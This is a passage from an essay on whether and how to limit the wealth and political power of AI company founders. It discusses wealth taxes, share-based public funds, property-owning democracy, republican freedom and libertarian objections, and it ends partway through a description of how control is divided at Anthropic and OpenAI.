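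Whether the rate should be 100% depends on the argument behind it. At that rate nobody gains financially from earning more, so the government may collect less than it would at a lower rate. Robeyns cites a consensus among economists that a top income tax rate of about 70% raises the most money. If the aim is to pay for urgent needs, she accepts that the government should choose the rate that raises the most. But the democratic argument does not depend on revenue, and she says that if political equality is all that matters, the rate should stay at 100% as long as this makes citizens more equal.

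Volacu and Dumitru accept a version of the revenue-raising policy but reject the 100% tax, partly because it would leave generous rich people with no surplus money to give to causes such as fighting climate change or helping new democracies. Timmer doubts that the rich are such fair judges of what others need, and points out that many moderately affluent people could pool their donations.

Lower rates would leave the largest fortunes far above any ceiling Robeyns has in mind. After thirty years of a 10% annual tax, the $100 billion fortune in the earlier example would still be about 3,200 times her political limit. Hanauer and Volsky favor an annual tax of 5% on wealth above $50 million and 10% on wealth above $250 million, but a very large fortune that grew by more than about 11% a year would keep growing despite the tax. Taxes like these would not cap fortunes, though they might still reduce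 the owners' power.

Timmer suggests limiting wealth through inheritance taxes instead. He describes a scheme named after the Italian philosopher Eugenio Rignano, under which a government taxes wealth lightly the first time it passes from parent to child and more heavily each time it passes on again. People would still have a strong reason to build up wealth for their children, but great fortunes would gradually disappear. But the tax would take decades to affect most AI fortunes, because their owners made the money themselves. They could use it freely for the rest of their lives and then leave much of it to their children.

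Robeyns also hopes that social norms will change. Governments could praise people who give money away, and people might work hard for esteem or because they enjoy the work. She is open to letting the rich meet their obligations through charities, if charities prove better than governments at meeting urgent needs. But when she measures how rich a person is, she does not subtract donations to political campaigns, the arts or the sciences, because the donor still has the power to decide which causes get the money.

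## The case for spreading ownership of AI capital widely

Capping the largest fortunes is one way to stop wealth from turning into political power. Another is to spread productive property so widely that no small group controls the economy. Two political theories support this second approach without requiring the cap that limitarians want, and since 2025 several people have proposed ways to carry it out with shares in AI companies.

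### Meade and Rawls on property-owning democracy

In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), the British economist James Meade imagined a country with highly automated factories and very few owners. The factories would need few workers, so wages would fall, and many people would end up as butlers and kitchen maids to the rich. Meade called this a "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise". He wanted property distributed much more equally, so that many more people would own some and have income besides their wages. He proposed heavy taxes on inheritances and large gifts, and more public spending on education.

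Meade called his goal a "property-owning democracy", a phrase he took from British Conservatives. The American philosopher John Rawls later used it for an economy that spreads ownership of productive capital widely from the start. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), Rawls contrasted this with "welfare-state capitalism", in which a few people own most of the capital and the government taxes some of the income to help those who have too little. He said welfare-state capitalism could not be fully just, although many readers had thought he was defending it.

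One of Rawls's reasons concerns political liberties, such as the rights to vote and to run for office. He thought these rights should have "fair value", meaning that equally able and motivated citizens should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy or winning office, whatever their economic class. Welfare benefits can keep people out of poverty, but they leave a few owners in control of the economy and, with it, much of politics. Rawls also feared something close to Krugman's spiral, in which these owners use the government to pass property laws that keep them in control.

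In *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy* (2009), Martin O'Neill illustrates a limit of welfare payments. He imagines a society in which a small elite makes all the decisions about investment and production, and the government redistributes money until everyone is equally well off. The elite would still decide what jobs there are and what they are like, so it would still have power over everyone else.

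### Whether rules on political money would be enough

Rawls's property-owning democracy would also have rules to keep money out of politics, such as public funding of parties. O'Neill asks whether these rules, which a welfare state could also adopt, might be enough on their own to give political liberties their fair value. Rawls relied on similar rules in replying to socialists who said that equal political rights under capitalism exist only on paper.

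O'Neill thinks Rawls needed evidence that the rules would fail as long as a few people owned most of the capital, but O'Neill does not claim that they would work. He still supports property-owning democracy, for a different reason. Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off, and O'Neill applies this to inequalities of power and status as well as money. Giving more people control over capital would reduce those inequalities in a way that welfare payments cannot.

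Rules on political money would probably do less to limit the power of AI companies than that of rich donors. In *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, Gardels praises Anthropic for resisting the Pentagon over the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Whether or not the company was right, it could resist because it had something the military wanted, and a limit on campaign donations would not have changed that.

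Meade's inheritance taxes, like Rignano's, would come too late for most AI fortunes, so a government would have to tax the founders' shares while they were alive. O'Neill sees a related weakness in a plan by the American law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott to give every young adult $80,000, paid for by taxing inheritances. Everyone would start adult life with some capital, but a few people could still come to own most of the capital in the economy.

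The philosopher Alan Thomas is more confident than O'Neill that political equality requires wide ownership. In *Republic of Equals* (2017), he combines Rawls's theory with a republican idea of freedom and argues that if every citizen had access to capital, markets could no longer put some people under the power of others.

### Freedom and the kindly master

"Republican" here refers to a tradition of thought that goes back to ancient Rome, not to the American party. Its best-known living defender, the philosopher Philip Pettit, understands freedom as non-domination, the absence of anyone's unchecked power. Icardi's limit on wealth is based on the same idea. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) describes a free person as someone who can make a standard range of choices under the law's protection, whatever others want them to choose.

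The usual example is a slave with a kindly master who never beats him and lets him choose his own work, friends and religion. Pettit thinks the slave is not free, even though nobody interferes with him, because he does all this with the master's permission, which the master could withdraw tomorrow. Knowing this, the slave has reason to watch the master's moods and avoid saying anything that might annoy him.

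In an earlier argument against the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Pettit pointed out that if freedom is the absence of interference, a slave could become free by flattering a cruel master until the master turned kind. But learning to please a master seems to be only a way of coping with slavery.

Pettit objects to power that its holder can use at will. A judge can send people to prison without dominating them, because the judge has to follow laws that citizens can challenge and change.

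Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that nobody could ever be free on Pettit's definition, because a large enough group of neighbors could always band together against someone. This seems less of a problem when the power belongs to one person, who can use it without organizing anyone. Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), suggests that the real wrong of slavery is being another person's inferior. Pettit replies to him in a new paper. The dispute may not matter much for AI companies, since Pettit and Kolodny could both object to an owner who has great power over other people and does not have to answer to them.

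### People who depend on an AI system

Several philosophers have applied ideas like these to computer systems. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) discusses automated systems that people use to exercise power over others, for example by determining what they can find out or what options they have. He thinks the justification for such power depends on its purpose, on how its holders use it, and on whether they are the right people to have it. In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, a commentary on Lazar's lectures, Jørgensen (2023) agrees that designing and managing these systems is a kind of governing. *Digital Domination* (2025) draws more directly on republican freedom, arguing that social media algorithms can influence what people think and do without their noticing, while users have little power over the algorithms in return.

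Pettit's example also applies to businesses that rely on AI. A small company might use one AI model for its accounts, customer service and software. If the contract lets the model's owner raise the price, change what the model will do or close the account at any time, and switching to another model would take months, the company depends on the owner's goodwill. It might hesitate to criticize the owner in public, even if the owner has always treated it well.

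The danger is small for many users. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users at 1 billion, but someone who uses it to write emails can easily switch to another chatbot. The argument is strongest where there is no good substitute, or where all the substitutes belong to a few owners who behave alike.

Even then, it may not support redistribution. A law could require AI companies to give notice before closing an account, treat customers equally and let them appeal to an independent body. This would check the owners' power without reducing their wealth. Pettit himself argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that equal freedom from domination is compatible with a good deal of material inequality.

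Republicans can reply that legal checks need people who can use them. Someone with no savings may be unable to afford a lawyer or leave an employer who mistreats them, and Pettit has defended a basic income partly for this reason. The checks also have to survive the owners' influence over politicians, which is why Icardi would limit wealth. The need for savings justifies ensuring that everyone has enough to be independent, but that does not require making anyone else less rich. Icardi's reply could justify shrinking the largest fortunes, but only if their owners can weaken the laws meant to restrain them. The answer to O'Neill's question about rules on political money depends on much the same evidence.

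### A tax paid in shares

Jeremy Bearer-Friend, who co-wrote the article recommending Paine's tax, wrote *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025) with Sarah Polcz, another American law professor. The paper proposes a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in new shares instead of cash. If a company with 90 shares issued 10 more to a public fund, the public would own 10% of the company, and the earlier shareholders' stake would fall from 100% to 90%. Nobody would have to sell anything, and the company would keep its cash.

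Bearer-Friend and Polcz chose a one-time tax because even a low annual rate would eventually give the public a controlling stake, which they did not want. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an annual tax of 2.5% of large companies' market value, payable in shares to a fund for all citizens. If the fund and the citizens kept all their shares, they would own half of each company after about 28 years.

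Senator Bernie Sanders used the two professors' design with a much higher rate in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales, including sales of data centers, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, so that the public would own part of the AI business only. Sanders estimates that the shares would be worth $7 trillion.

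The meaning of "50%" is not obvious. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, which criticizes the bill, points out that the shares have to be newly issued. If a company with 100 shares issued 50 more, the public would own a third of it. To give the public half, as Sanders intends, the company would have to issue 100.

If a tax put half of Anthropic in public hands, a co-founder's $20 billion stake would fall to about $10 billion, assuming the company's total value stayed the same. California's proposed 5% tax on billionaires would take far less. But a retired teacher with $10,000 in Anthropic shares would also lose half. The tax is a blunt way to reduce the power of the very rich because it depends on what people own rather than how rich they are.

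Sanders also wants the fund to pay out 5% of its value each year, initially more than $1,000 for every American. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, by the legal scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah (2026), points out that AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, a 2026 post on the blog of the Law and Political Economy (LPE) Project, Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that such a large fund could sell shares regularly without losing influence over the companies. That seems too optimistic, because a fund that started with half of a company and sold 5% of its holding every year would own about 30% of the company after ten years and 18% after twenty.

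The fund could borrow against its shares instead, as founders do. This would work as long as the shares gained value faster than the debt grew.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), which warned about concentrated wealth and power, proposes a "Public Wealth Fund" to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund could buy shares in AI companies and in other companies that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI says policymakers and AI companies should work out together where the initial money would come from. It calls its ideas early and exploratory, and has since paid for research comparing such funds with employee ownership and other models. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* dismisses the paper as marketing.

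The passage on the fund, which Gardels quotes, is about sharing returns and does not mention votes. A fund that held no votes could make every citizen richer and leave the founders as powerful as before. That would help with poverty and perhaps inequality, but it would not give citizens the control over capital that O'Neill wants. They would be more like people who live on a generous welfare payment.

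Altman has since suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to the public (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). President Trump also likes the idea of public ownership, and both men have said that the administration is working on a voluntary scheme. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect that the companies would privately offer non-voting shares or a share of revenue in return for lighter regulation. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, likewise suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want protection from regulation. If so, the scheme could increase the companies' political power.

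Sanders's summary of his bill says that Anthropic, too, proposed national funds with stakes in AI. This slightly overstates Anthropic's position, because the company listed such funds among ideas for a scenario of dramatic job losses and said the proposals were not necessarily its own positions.

### Who would vote the shares

The government could give the shares to citizens individually, which would be closest to what Meade and Rawls had in mind. But if the public's half of a company were divided equally, each American would have far less than a millionth of the votes and little reason to study how to use them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect that most people would be passive shareholders, leaving the existing managers in charge. Many would also sell their shares. When Russia gave its citizens privatization vouchers in the early 1990s, many people quickly sold theirs for very little.

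Bearer-Friend and Polcz therefore think a public fund would have more influence, and Sanders agrees. Under his bill, a seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would choose the members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. Sanders writes in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the government would also have as many board seats as the other shareholders. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority, unless a founder's special voting rights prevented it. To pass its own proposals, it would need some support from other shareholders, which should be easy to find when many of them do not vote.

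The plan would take power from founders and give much of it to a few officials. The bill allows up to four of the seven commissioners to come from the same party, and those four could decide by majority how to cast half the votes in every large American AI company. No founder has that kind of power across the whole industry. A customer who had a dispute with one company could no longer count on its rivals being independent.

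The commissioners would at least have legal duties, which founders do not have in the same form. They would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and the fund's solvency, and follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which has some protection from political pressure. But five broad goals leave a lot of room for choice. For instance, blocking a new model might protect workers but reduce competition, so the commissioners could defend either vote.

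Pettit's theory can be used against the commission as well as against founders, because he thinks governments can dominate people too. A commission that happened to be wise and fair would be like the kindly master. The test is what a worse commission could do and whether citizens could stop it. Bearer-Friend and Polcz themselves give a reason to worry when they complain that orders from the executive branch forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline abruptly, which the government did without owning half of the company.

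Ownership could also make the government a worse regulator. Critics of its 2025 investment in the chipmaker Intel asked whether officials would act as stewards of the nation or as shareholders. Sanders's annual payments would give voters the same conflict of interest. If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, each American's payment would fall by about $100. Avi-Yonah also sees a danger for politicians, since voters may blame the government for any harm done by companies it partly owns.

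Avi-Yonah would rather give the government a "golden share", which carries special control rights however little of the company its holder owns. The US government has one in US Steel. He thinks the main benefit of public ownership is the power to regulate, and he suggests that AI companies may eventually need to be treated like public utilities. A golden share would not create a fund whose value depended on the companies' success, so officials would have less reason to go easy on them. It also would not reduce the founders' wealth. Republicans could accept a golden share if the law said clearly which decisions the government could veto and let companies challenge those vetoes in court. People who value private fortunes as a counterweight to the state would still object to giving it this power over AI companies.

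## The case against using taxes to limit wealth

A wealth tax takes property from people who mostly got it legally. Some philosophers think this is wrong however much power the property gives its owners. Other opponents accept that the power is a problem but think a tax would make it worse, or that governments have better ways to deal with it.

### Nozick and the basketball player

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of the objection from rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his "entitlement theory", people are entitled to what they have if they fairly acquired it when nobody owned it, or received it by gift or exchange from someone entitled to it. A further principle requires redress for past theft and fraud. Under this theory, how much one person has compared with another does not matter. Nozick contrasted it with "patterned" theories, which judge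 a society by whether its holdings fit some formula, such as equal shares.

Nozick's example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Suppose everyone starts with equal shares, and Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each ticket to his team's home games. A million people come to see him over the season, so he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. The fans chose to spend their money this way, and people who stayed at home have as much as before. To restore equal shares, the government would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the money back. Nozick thought the same would happen to any pattern of distribution, as Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2024* (2024) explains. Fraser Institute's *How Liberty Upsets Patterns* (2023) argues that insisting on equal shares is incoherent, because someone who considers them just presumably thinks people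 may spend their shares, but has to object when they do.

AI founders can make a similar argument, since nobody had to pay $83 for a share in Anthropic. Under Nozick's theory, it also matters how a company got what it used, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. But the remedy for a wrong like that is to compensate the authors, not to tax everyone worth more than $50 million.

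Nozick also thought that a government may not violate one person's rights even to prevent others from violating more. LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* gives the example of punishing an innocent person to calm a mob. This principle is a particular problem for a tax meant to limit political power, because the tax would fall on founders who had never given money to a politician.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in 1977 that Chamberlain's wealth could give him power over people who never bought a ticket. He thought this was a reason to limit what anyone may own, however they acquired it. The example makes Cohen's worry look small, because $250,000 in 1974 is less than $2 million in today's money, well under even Robeyns's political limit. The case of a founder with $20 billion supports Cohen's argument much better than Nozick's.

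### Whether people own their income before tax

Murphy and Nagel (2002), in *The Myth of Ownership*, question whether a tax takes anything that already belongs to the taxpayer. They argue that markets cannot exist without government, or government without taxes. Money, banks, corporations, patents and stock exchanges all depend on laws that taxes pay for. A person owns whatever the whole system of rules, including tax law, leaves them. So nobody can object to a tax just because it reduces what they had before tax.

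In *Taxation and the Moral Authority of Conventions*, Wendt thinks Murphy and Nagel mean that people have no moral claim to pre-tax holdings in the first place, which is a stronger claim than that the rich owe the government something for its services. If a wealth tax did infringe a property right, it might still be permissible, just as a hiker may break into a cabin to survive a thunderstorm. But Wendt thinks the hiker would owe the owner compensation, and compensating billionaires for a tax meant to make them less rich would defeat the tax's purpose.

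Murphy and Nagel's argument works especially well for AI fortunes. Perhaps Robinson Crusoe could own a canoe without any laws, but not 1.3% of Anthropic, because laws create companies.

The argument has limits. *On The Right to Private Property and Entitlement to One's Income* accepts that people have no right to their pre-tax income but denies that this follows from property being a convention. People might have a right to the fruits of their labor, but nobody can say what those fruits are without rules about fair prices and bargaining. Wendt accepts that taxation as such infringes nobody's moral rights, but he thinks excessive taxation does, because the moral reasons for having property at all set standards for what owners should be able to keep. A 100% tax above a ceiling is more open to this objection than an annual tax of 2%.

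Even if Murphy and Nagel are right, they have removed an objection to a wealth tax without giving a reason to adopt one. They would judge the whole economic system by its results, so the case for the tax would still depend on its effects.

### Private money as a check on the state

In the tenth century, a Byzantine emperor forbade poor peasants to sell their land to wealthy nobles, saying he was protecting the poor. In *Wealth and Power*, Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen think his real motive was probably to keep the land away from aristocrats who might challenge him. A modern government could have the same motive for taxing billionaires.

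The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1981), an essay first published in the early 1960s, that private fortunes protect dissent. He thought the total amount of political power was nearly fixed, so when one official gained power, another tended to lose it. Economic power, in his view, is easier to spread among many people, because a country can always have another millionaire but cannot easily have a second president. He concluded that economic power can check political power as long as different people hold the two.

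Friedman asked how someone could campaign for capitalism in a socialist country, even if its leaders sincerely wanted to allow it. The state would be his only possible employer, and he would have to get paper, a printer and a hall from its agencies. To raise money through small donations, he would first have to persuade many people, which itself takes money. In a capitalist country he would need only a few rich backers. Friedrich Engels, for example, supported Karl Marx with money from business. American capitalists have often paid for attacks on capitalism, as the Fraser Institute (2022) notes in its account of Friedman's argument.

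AI could make this argument more important. If governments no longer needed workers or soldiers, as Kulveit fears, people with independent fortunes might be among the few who could still pay for lawyers, reporters and engineers to resist the government. A tax that moved trillions of dollars from founders to the treasury could weaken these people while strengthening the state. The danger would be smaller if the government had to pay the money directly to citizens.

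But Friedman's argument depends more on the number of patrons than on the size of their fortunes. Engels left about £25,000 when he died in 1895, a few million pounds in today's money, so Robeyns's political limit would probably not have affected him. Some kinds of opposition, such as starting a television network, cost more than Engels had, but several smaller investors could share the cost.

The patrons also have to differ in their views. If each has a 1% chance of backing an unpopular cause and they decide independently, a cause with 1,000 possible patrons is almost certain to find at least one, while a cause with ten has about a 10% chance. If the patrons all think alike, the chance is 1% however many there are. AI founders disagree about many things, but they share an interest in how governments treat AI companies and large fortunes.

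Milton Friedman credited the market with defeating the Hollywood blacklist, under which the film industry refused to hire suspected communists from 1947. The screenwriter Dalton Trumbo kept working under a false name, and won an Oscar, because a producer wanted the best script he could buy. Friedman doubted that a state film industry would have hired him. But private studios, acting together and in line with what powerful politicians wanted, had kept Trumbo from working under his own name for more than a decade.

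Patrons who are close to the government are not much of a check on it either. Brookings' *Can billionaires buy democracy* notes that Musk was not the only billionaire President Trump brought into his administration. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm is a major backer of AI and defense companies, took seats on two government advisory boards that deal with those industries, according to Fair Observer's *The End of the Negotiation*. Friedman said that private enterprise was not enough to make a country free, citing fascist Italy and Spain. His argument depends on economic and political power being in separate hands, which many advocates of a wealth tax also want.

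### Regulating political money instead

If the problem with great fortunes is that they buy influence, a government could try to prevent that directly. In his debate with Hanauer and Volsky, Ben Ritz agrees that politicians spend too much time asking donors for money, but he thinks the remedy is better campaign finance and government ethics rules.

The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave this approach a philosophical basis in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argued that different goods belong to different "spheres", each with its own principle of distribution. Medical care should go to people who need it, public offices to people who are qualified, and votes to everyone equally. Money should buy only commodities. Walzer did not think it unjust in itself for one person to have more yachts than another. He objected when success in one sphere brought advantages in the others, as when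 a rich person can buy an acquittal or a seat in the Senate. He therefore wanted governments to block certain exchanges, as they already do with the sale of votes. Because he knew that money tends to buy things outside its sphere anyway, he also supported some redistribution through taxes.

Bennett and colleagues call rules that keep money out of politics "insulation". If insulation worked perfectly, nobody would need a wealth tax to protect democracy. Since it never does, they expect insulation and redistribution will usually work better together than either would alone.

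Sweden may be the best example for people who would rather insulate politics from money than tax wealth. It has more billionaires per person than the US, by Forbes's count, and it abolished its wealth tax in 2007. Yet even *Wealth, Power, and Equality* (2025), which argues for complete equality of wealth, concedes that money buys much less political influence there. A skeptic might still wonder whether rich Swedes helped end the wealth tax.

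American law gives Congress less power to insulate politics from wealth. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to limit what people give to candidates, because large gifts can lead to corruption. But it struck down limits on what people spend independently of a candidate, and on what candidates spend on their own campaigns. It also held that the government may not restrict some people's speech to make others' voices count for more, so Congress cannot limit rich people's political spending on the grounds that they have too much influence.

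In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court extended the protection of independent spending to corporations and unions. A lower court soon applied the same reasoning to donations. This led to the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. In 2026, an American can give a candidate for Congress only $3,500 per election, but can give $100 million to a super PAC supporting that candidate. The AI industry now has its own super PACs.

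Hanauer and Volsky support a wealth tax partly by saying that billionaires' political spending has risen 160-fold since *Citizens United*. The figure also supports Ritz's argument, because billionaires' wealth has grown far less. Much of the increase must therefore have another cause, and a change in campaign finance rules is an obvious candidate.

The Court still allows Congress to require disclosure and to offer candidates public money. Seattle, for example, gives residents vouchers to donate to local candidates. If every American adult used a $25 voucher, candidates would receive about $6.5 billion, over three times what 150 billionaires spent on federal races in 2024. Vouchers also avoid a problem Friedman saw with public funding for dissidents, because citizens rather than officials choose who gets the money. But fewer than one in ten Seattle residents have used their vouchers in any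 one election. At that rate, the national scheme would provide less than $650 million.

### Influence the rules do not reach

Rich people can also get around campaign finance rules. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Can Democracy and Billionaires Coexist* describes how billionaires give to non-profits whose main purpose is not politics, which then pass the money on to support candidates without revealing its source. Congress could close that loophole. But campaign finance law did not cover Musk's $44 billion purchase of Twitter in 2022, which gave him influence over what millions of people read about politics.

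In *Plutocratic Democracy, Elon Musk, and the Limits of Campaign Finance Reform*, Peale and Charles (2026) argue that politicians now depend on a few very rich people for infrastructure, expertise and communication as well as money. Peale and Charles think these people want to govern, not just influence those who do. Similar problems exist outside the US. *Limiting lifetime inheritances and gifts* observes that in the European Union, individuals differ vastly in their ability to turn money into influence, even though donations by businesses are largely restricted.

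The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. That would make a wealth tax unworkable if it counts as direct, which the Supreme Court has not decided. Liberal Currents' *Billionaires Are Hoarding Power, Not Money* concludes that Americans should tax billionaires because the First Amendment makes it so hard to limit political spending, but this assumes that wealth taxes face smaller constitutional obstacles.

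*Wealth, Power, and Equality* gives a different reason why insulation is not enough. Rich people can pay others to do what they want, and the paper considers this a form of power even when the offer makes the other person better off. If a doctor has the only cure for your illness and will give it to you if you become his servant, he has power over you, even though you would have died without him. No law on donations would remove the power to pay people. But a dentist can also pay a cleaner, so the argument doesn't justify taxing only billionaires. It also concerns power over individuals more than power over governments.

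### Flanigan and Freiman's defense of billionaires

In *Wealth Without Limits*, Flanigan and Freiman (2022) argue that taxing billionaires out of existence would do more harm than good. They think billionaires are usually better placed than public officials to help the poor and to solve problems that need many people to cooperate. In *Don't hate billionaires like Jeff Bezos*, an interview with Mohamed, they point out that the US government spends much more on middle-class retirees than on fighting poverty, while billionaires often give to the poorest people in the world. They also say most people who get rich in a market do so by selling something others are glad to buy.

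The Bush Center's *In defense of billionaires* cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2% of the value of their inventions, while consumers get the rest. If that held for an AI founder with $20 billion, everyone else would have gained nearly $1 trillion. But Nordhaus estimated an average across many industries, and nobody knows the figure for AI. The estimate also does not measure how much innovation a tax would prevent, which would require evidence about investment and start-ups.

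Flanigan and Freiman compare the political influence of billionaires with that of politicians, who have far more power than ordinary citizens. They argue that corporate leaders tend to be more accountable than public officials, because a company has to persuade its customers to pay, whereas a government can threaten people who don't pay.

There is some truth in this. Tesla's European sales fell by about a quarter in 2025, partly because Musk's politics had put buyers off. But his fortune has roughly doubled since the start of that year. People also have little influence over a company whose products they don't buy, and customers with more money have more say, whereas voters have one vote each and can remove an official from office.

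The argument from charity depends on which billionaires one looks at. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2014 estimate that the heirs to the Walmart fortune had given their family foundation only about 0.04% of their wealth. Political power can also undo a lot of charity. *Tax the Wealthy, Not Wealth* (Cummins-Smith, 2026) cites Musk's part in dismantling USAID, the agency that ran most American foreign aid. That should be weighed against what billionaires give to the world's poorest people.

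Sam Altman made a simpler version of the argument from benefits in July 2025. The Prindle Institute quotes him as saying he would rather hear how candidates will give everyone "the stuff billionaires have" than how they will eliminate billionaires. AI might make most of that stuff cheap, but it could not give everyone a billionaire's political influence, because that influence consists of having more say than other people.

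### Critics who would tax the rich in other ways

Cummins-Smith opposes wealth taxes, though he wants the rich to pay more and agrees that concentrated wealth can be dangerous. He also rejects another writer's proposal to take everything above $100 million. He notes that only three of the twelve rich countries that had a wealth tax in 1990 still have one. He thinks wealth taxes have done little to raise revenue or reduce inequality, and that campaigning for them distracts people from better reforms. He also complains that Congress has cut a fund for enforcing existing taxes from $45 billion to $3.8 billion.

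Ritz suggests several alternatives, including higher taxes on capital gains and a progressive tax on inheritances. These could eventually raise a lot of money from AI founders. Suppose a founder died with $20 billion of shares that had cost almost nothing, and Congress taxed the gain at death at today's top rate of 23.8%. The heirs would receive about $9 billion after the 40% estate tax, assuming the founder had not used trusts or foundations to avoid it. But like Meade's inheritance taxes, Ritz's would mostly come too late to limit the power of the people who now run AI companies.

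Some supporters of taxing billionaires also have doubts. In *Billionaires*, Anlar (2026) sees extreme wealth as a concentration of power but warns that taxing a handful of people could leave wider inequalities untouched. That concern matters less if the tax is meant to limit power.

### What each side would have to show

Opponents who agree with Friedman would need to find cases in which very large fortunes, not just comfortable ones, sustained opposition to a government. Ritz would need to show that rules the Supreme Court allows could restrain a billionaire willing to buy a social network. Flanigan and Freiman would need to compare what the taxed money would have done in private hands with what the government would do with it, because examples of generous billionaires are not enough.

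Advocates of the tax have to show that it would reduce the influence of the very rich by more than cheaper reforms could. They also need a plan for the revenue that does not simply hand that influence to whoever runs the government. Such evidence would not persuade people who share Nozick's view of rights. But many people think property rights should give way to a serious enough threat, and for them it matters how serious a threat these fortunes pose.

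## The case for keeping founders in control of safety-minded AI companies

Another objection to a wealth tax concerns only mission-driven labs, the few AI companies whose founders or charter put a public purpose, such as safety, ahead of profit. Making AI safer can cost money, for instance when a lab delays a profitable model to test it further. People who trust a lab's founders expect them to accept such costs and expect outside shareholders to refuse, because most people buy shares to make money. A wealth tax would force the founders to sell shares, and normally the votes attached to them. The tax would therefore weaken the founders' control at the labs most likely to be careful and do nothing for safety at the others.

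Someone who thinks billionaires have too much political power could still accept this argument if they think a careless AI company is the greater danger.

### How Anthropic divides control

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, in this case developing advanced AI responsibly. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), this status protects the directors from investor lawsuits if they put safety ahead of the share price.

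Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's five classes of stock. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the number of directors each group elects.

| Holder | What the shares vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Four of the seven directors | No |
| The co-founders' joint company (Class F) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
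| The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders (Class A) | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners (Class N) | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Employees other than the co-founders (Class E) | A few limited matters | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect the company's mission. It has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company. Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, chairs it, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, is a member. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They therefore act mainly by choosing directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the company must also warn the Trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently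 capable model.

The Trust could lose its majority on the board. A board committee can reject the Trust's choice for one of its four seats and let the employees decide. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* If the employees sided with the founders, the Trust could be sure of only three directors, the same number that the founders elect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

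The Trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that directors chosen by the Trust first became a majority in April 2026. One of them resigned the next month, and the Trust had not replaced him by late October. That left the board with three directors chosen by the Trust and three others. Under the charter in force before the company listed its shares, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

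### What the OpenAI Foundation can do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later set up a business under the non-profit's control. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That stake would not normally be enough to control a company, but an agreement with California's attorney general confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director. The foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety standards.

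In ordinary cases, though, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after hearing from an internal advisory group. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so to a large extent they supervise themselves. Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

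Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and the 2025 restructuring gave him none. He controls the company through his job, which he could lose only if the directors dismissed him.

### Whether a tax would take control away

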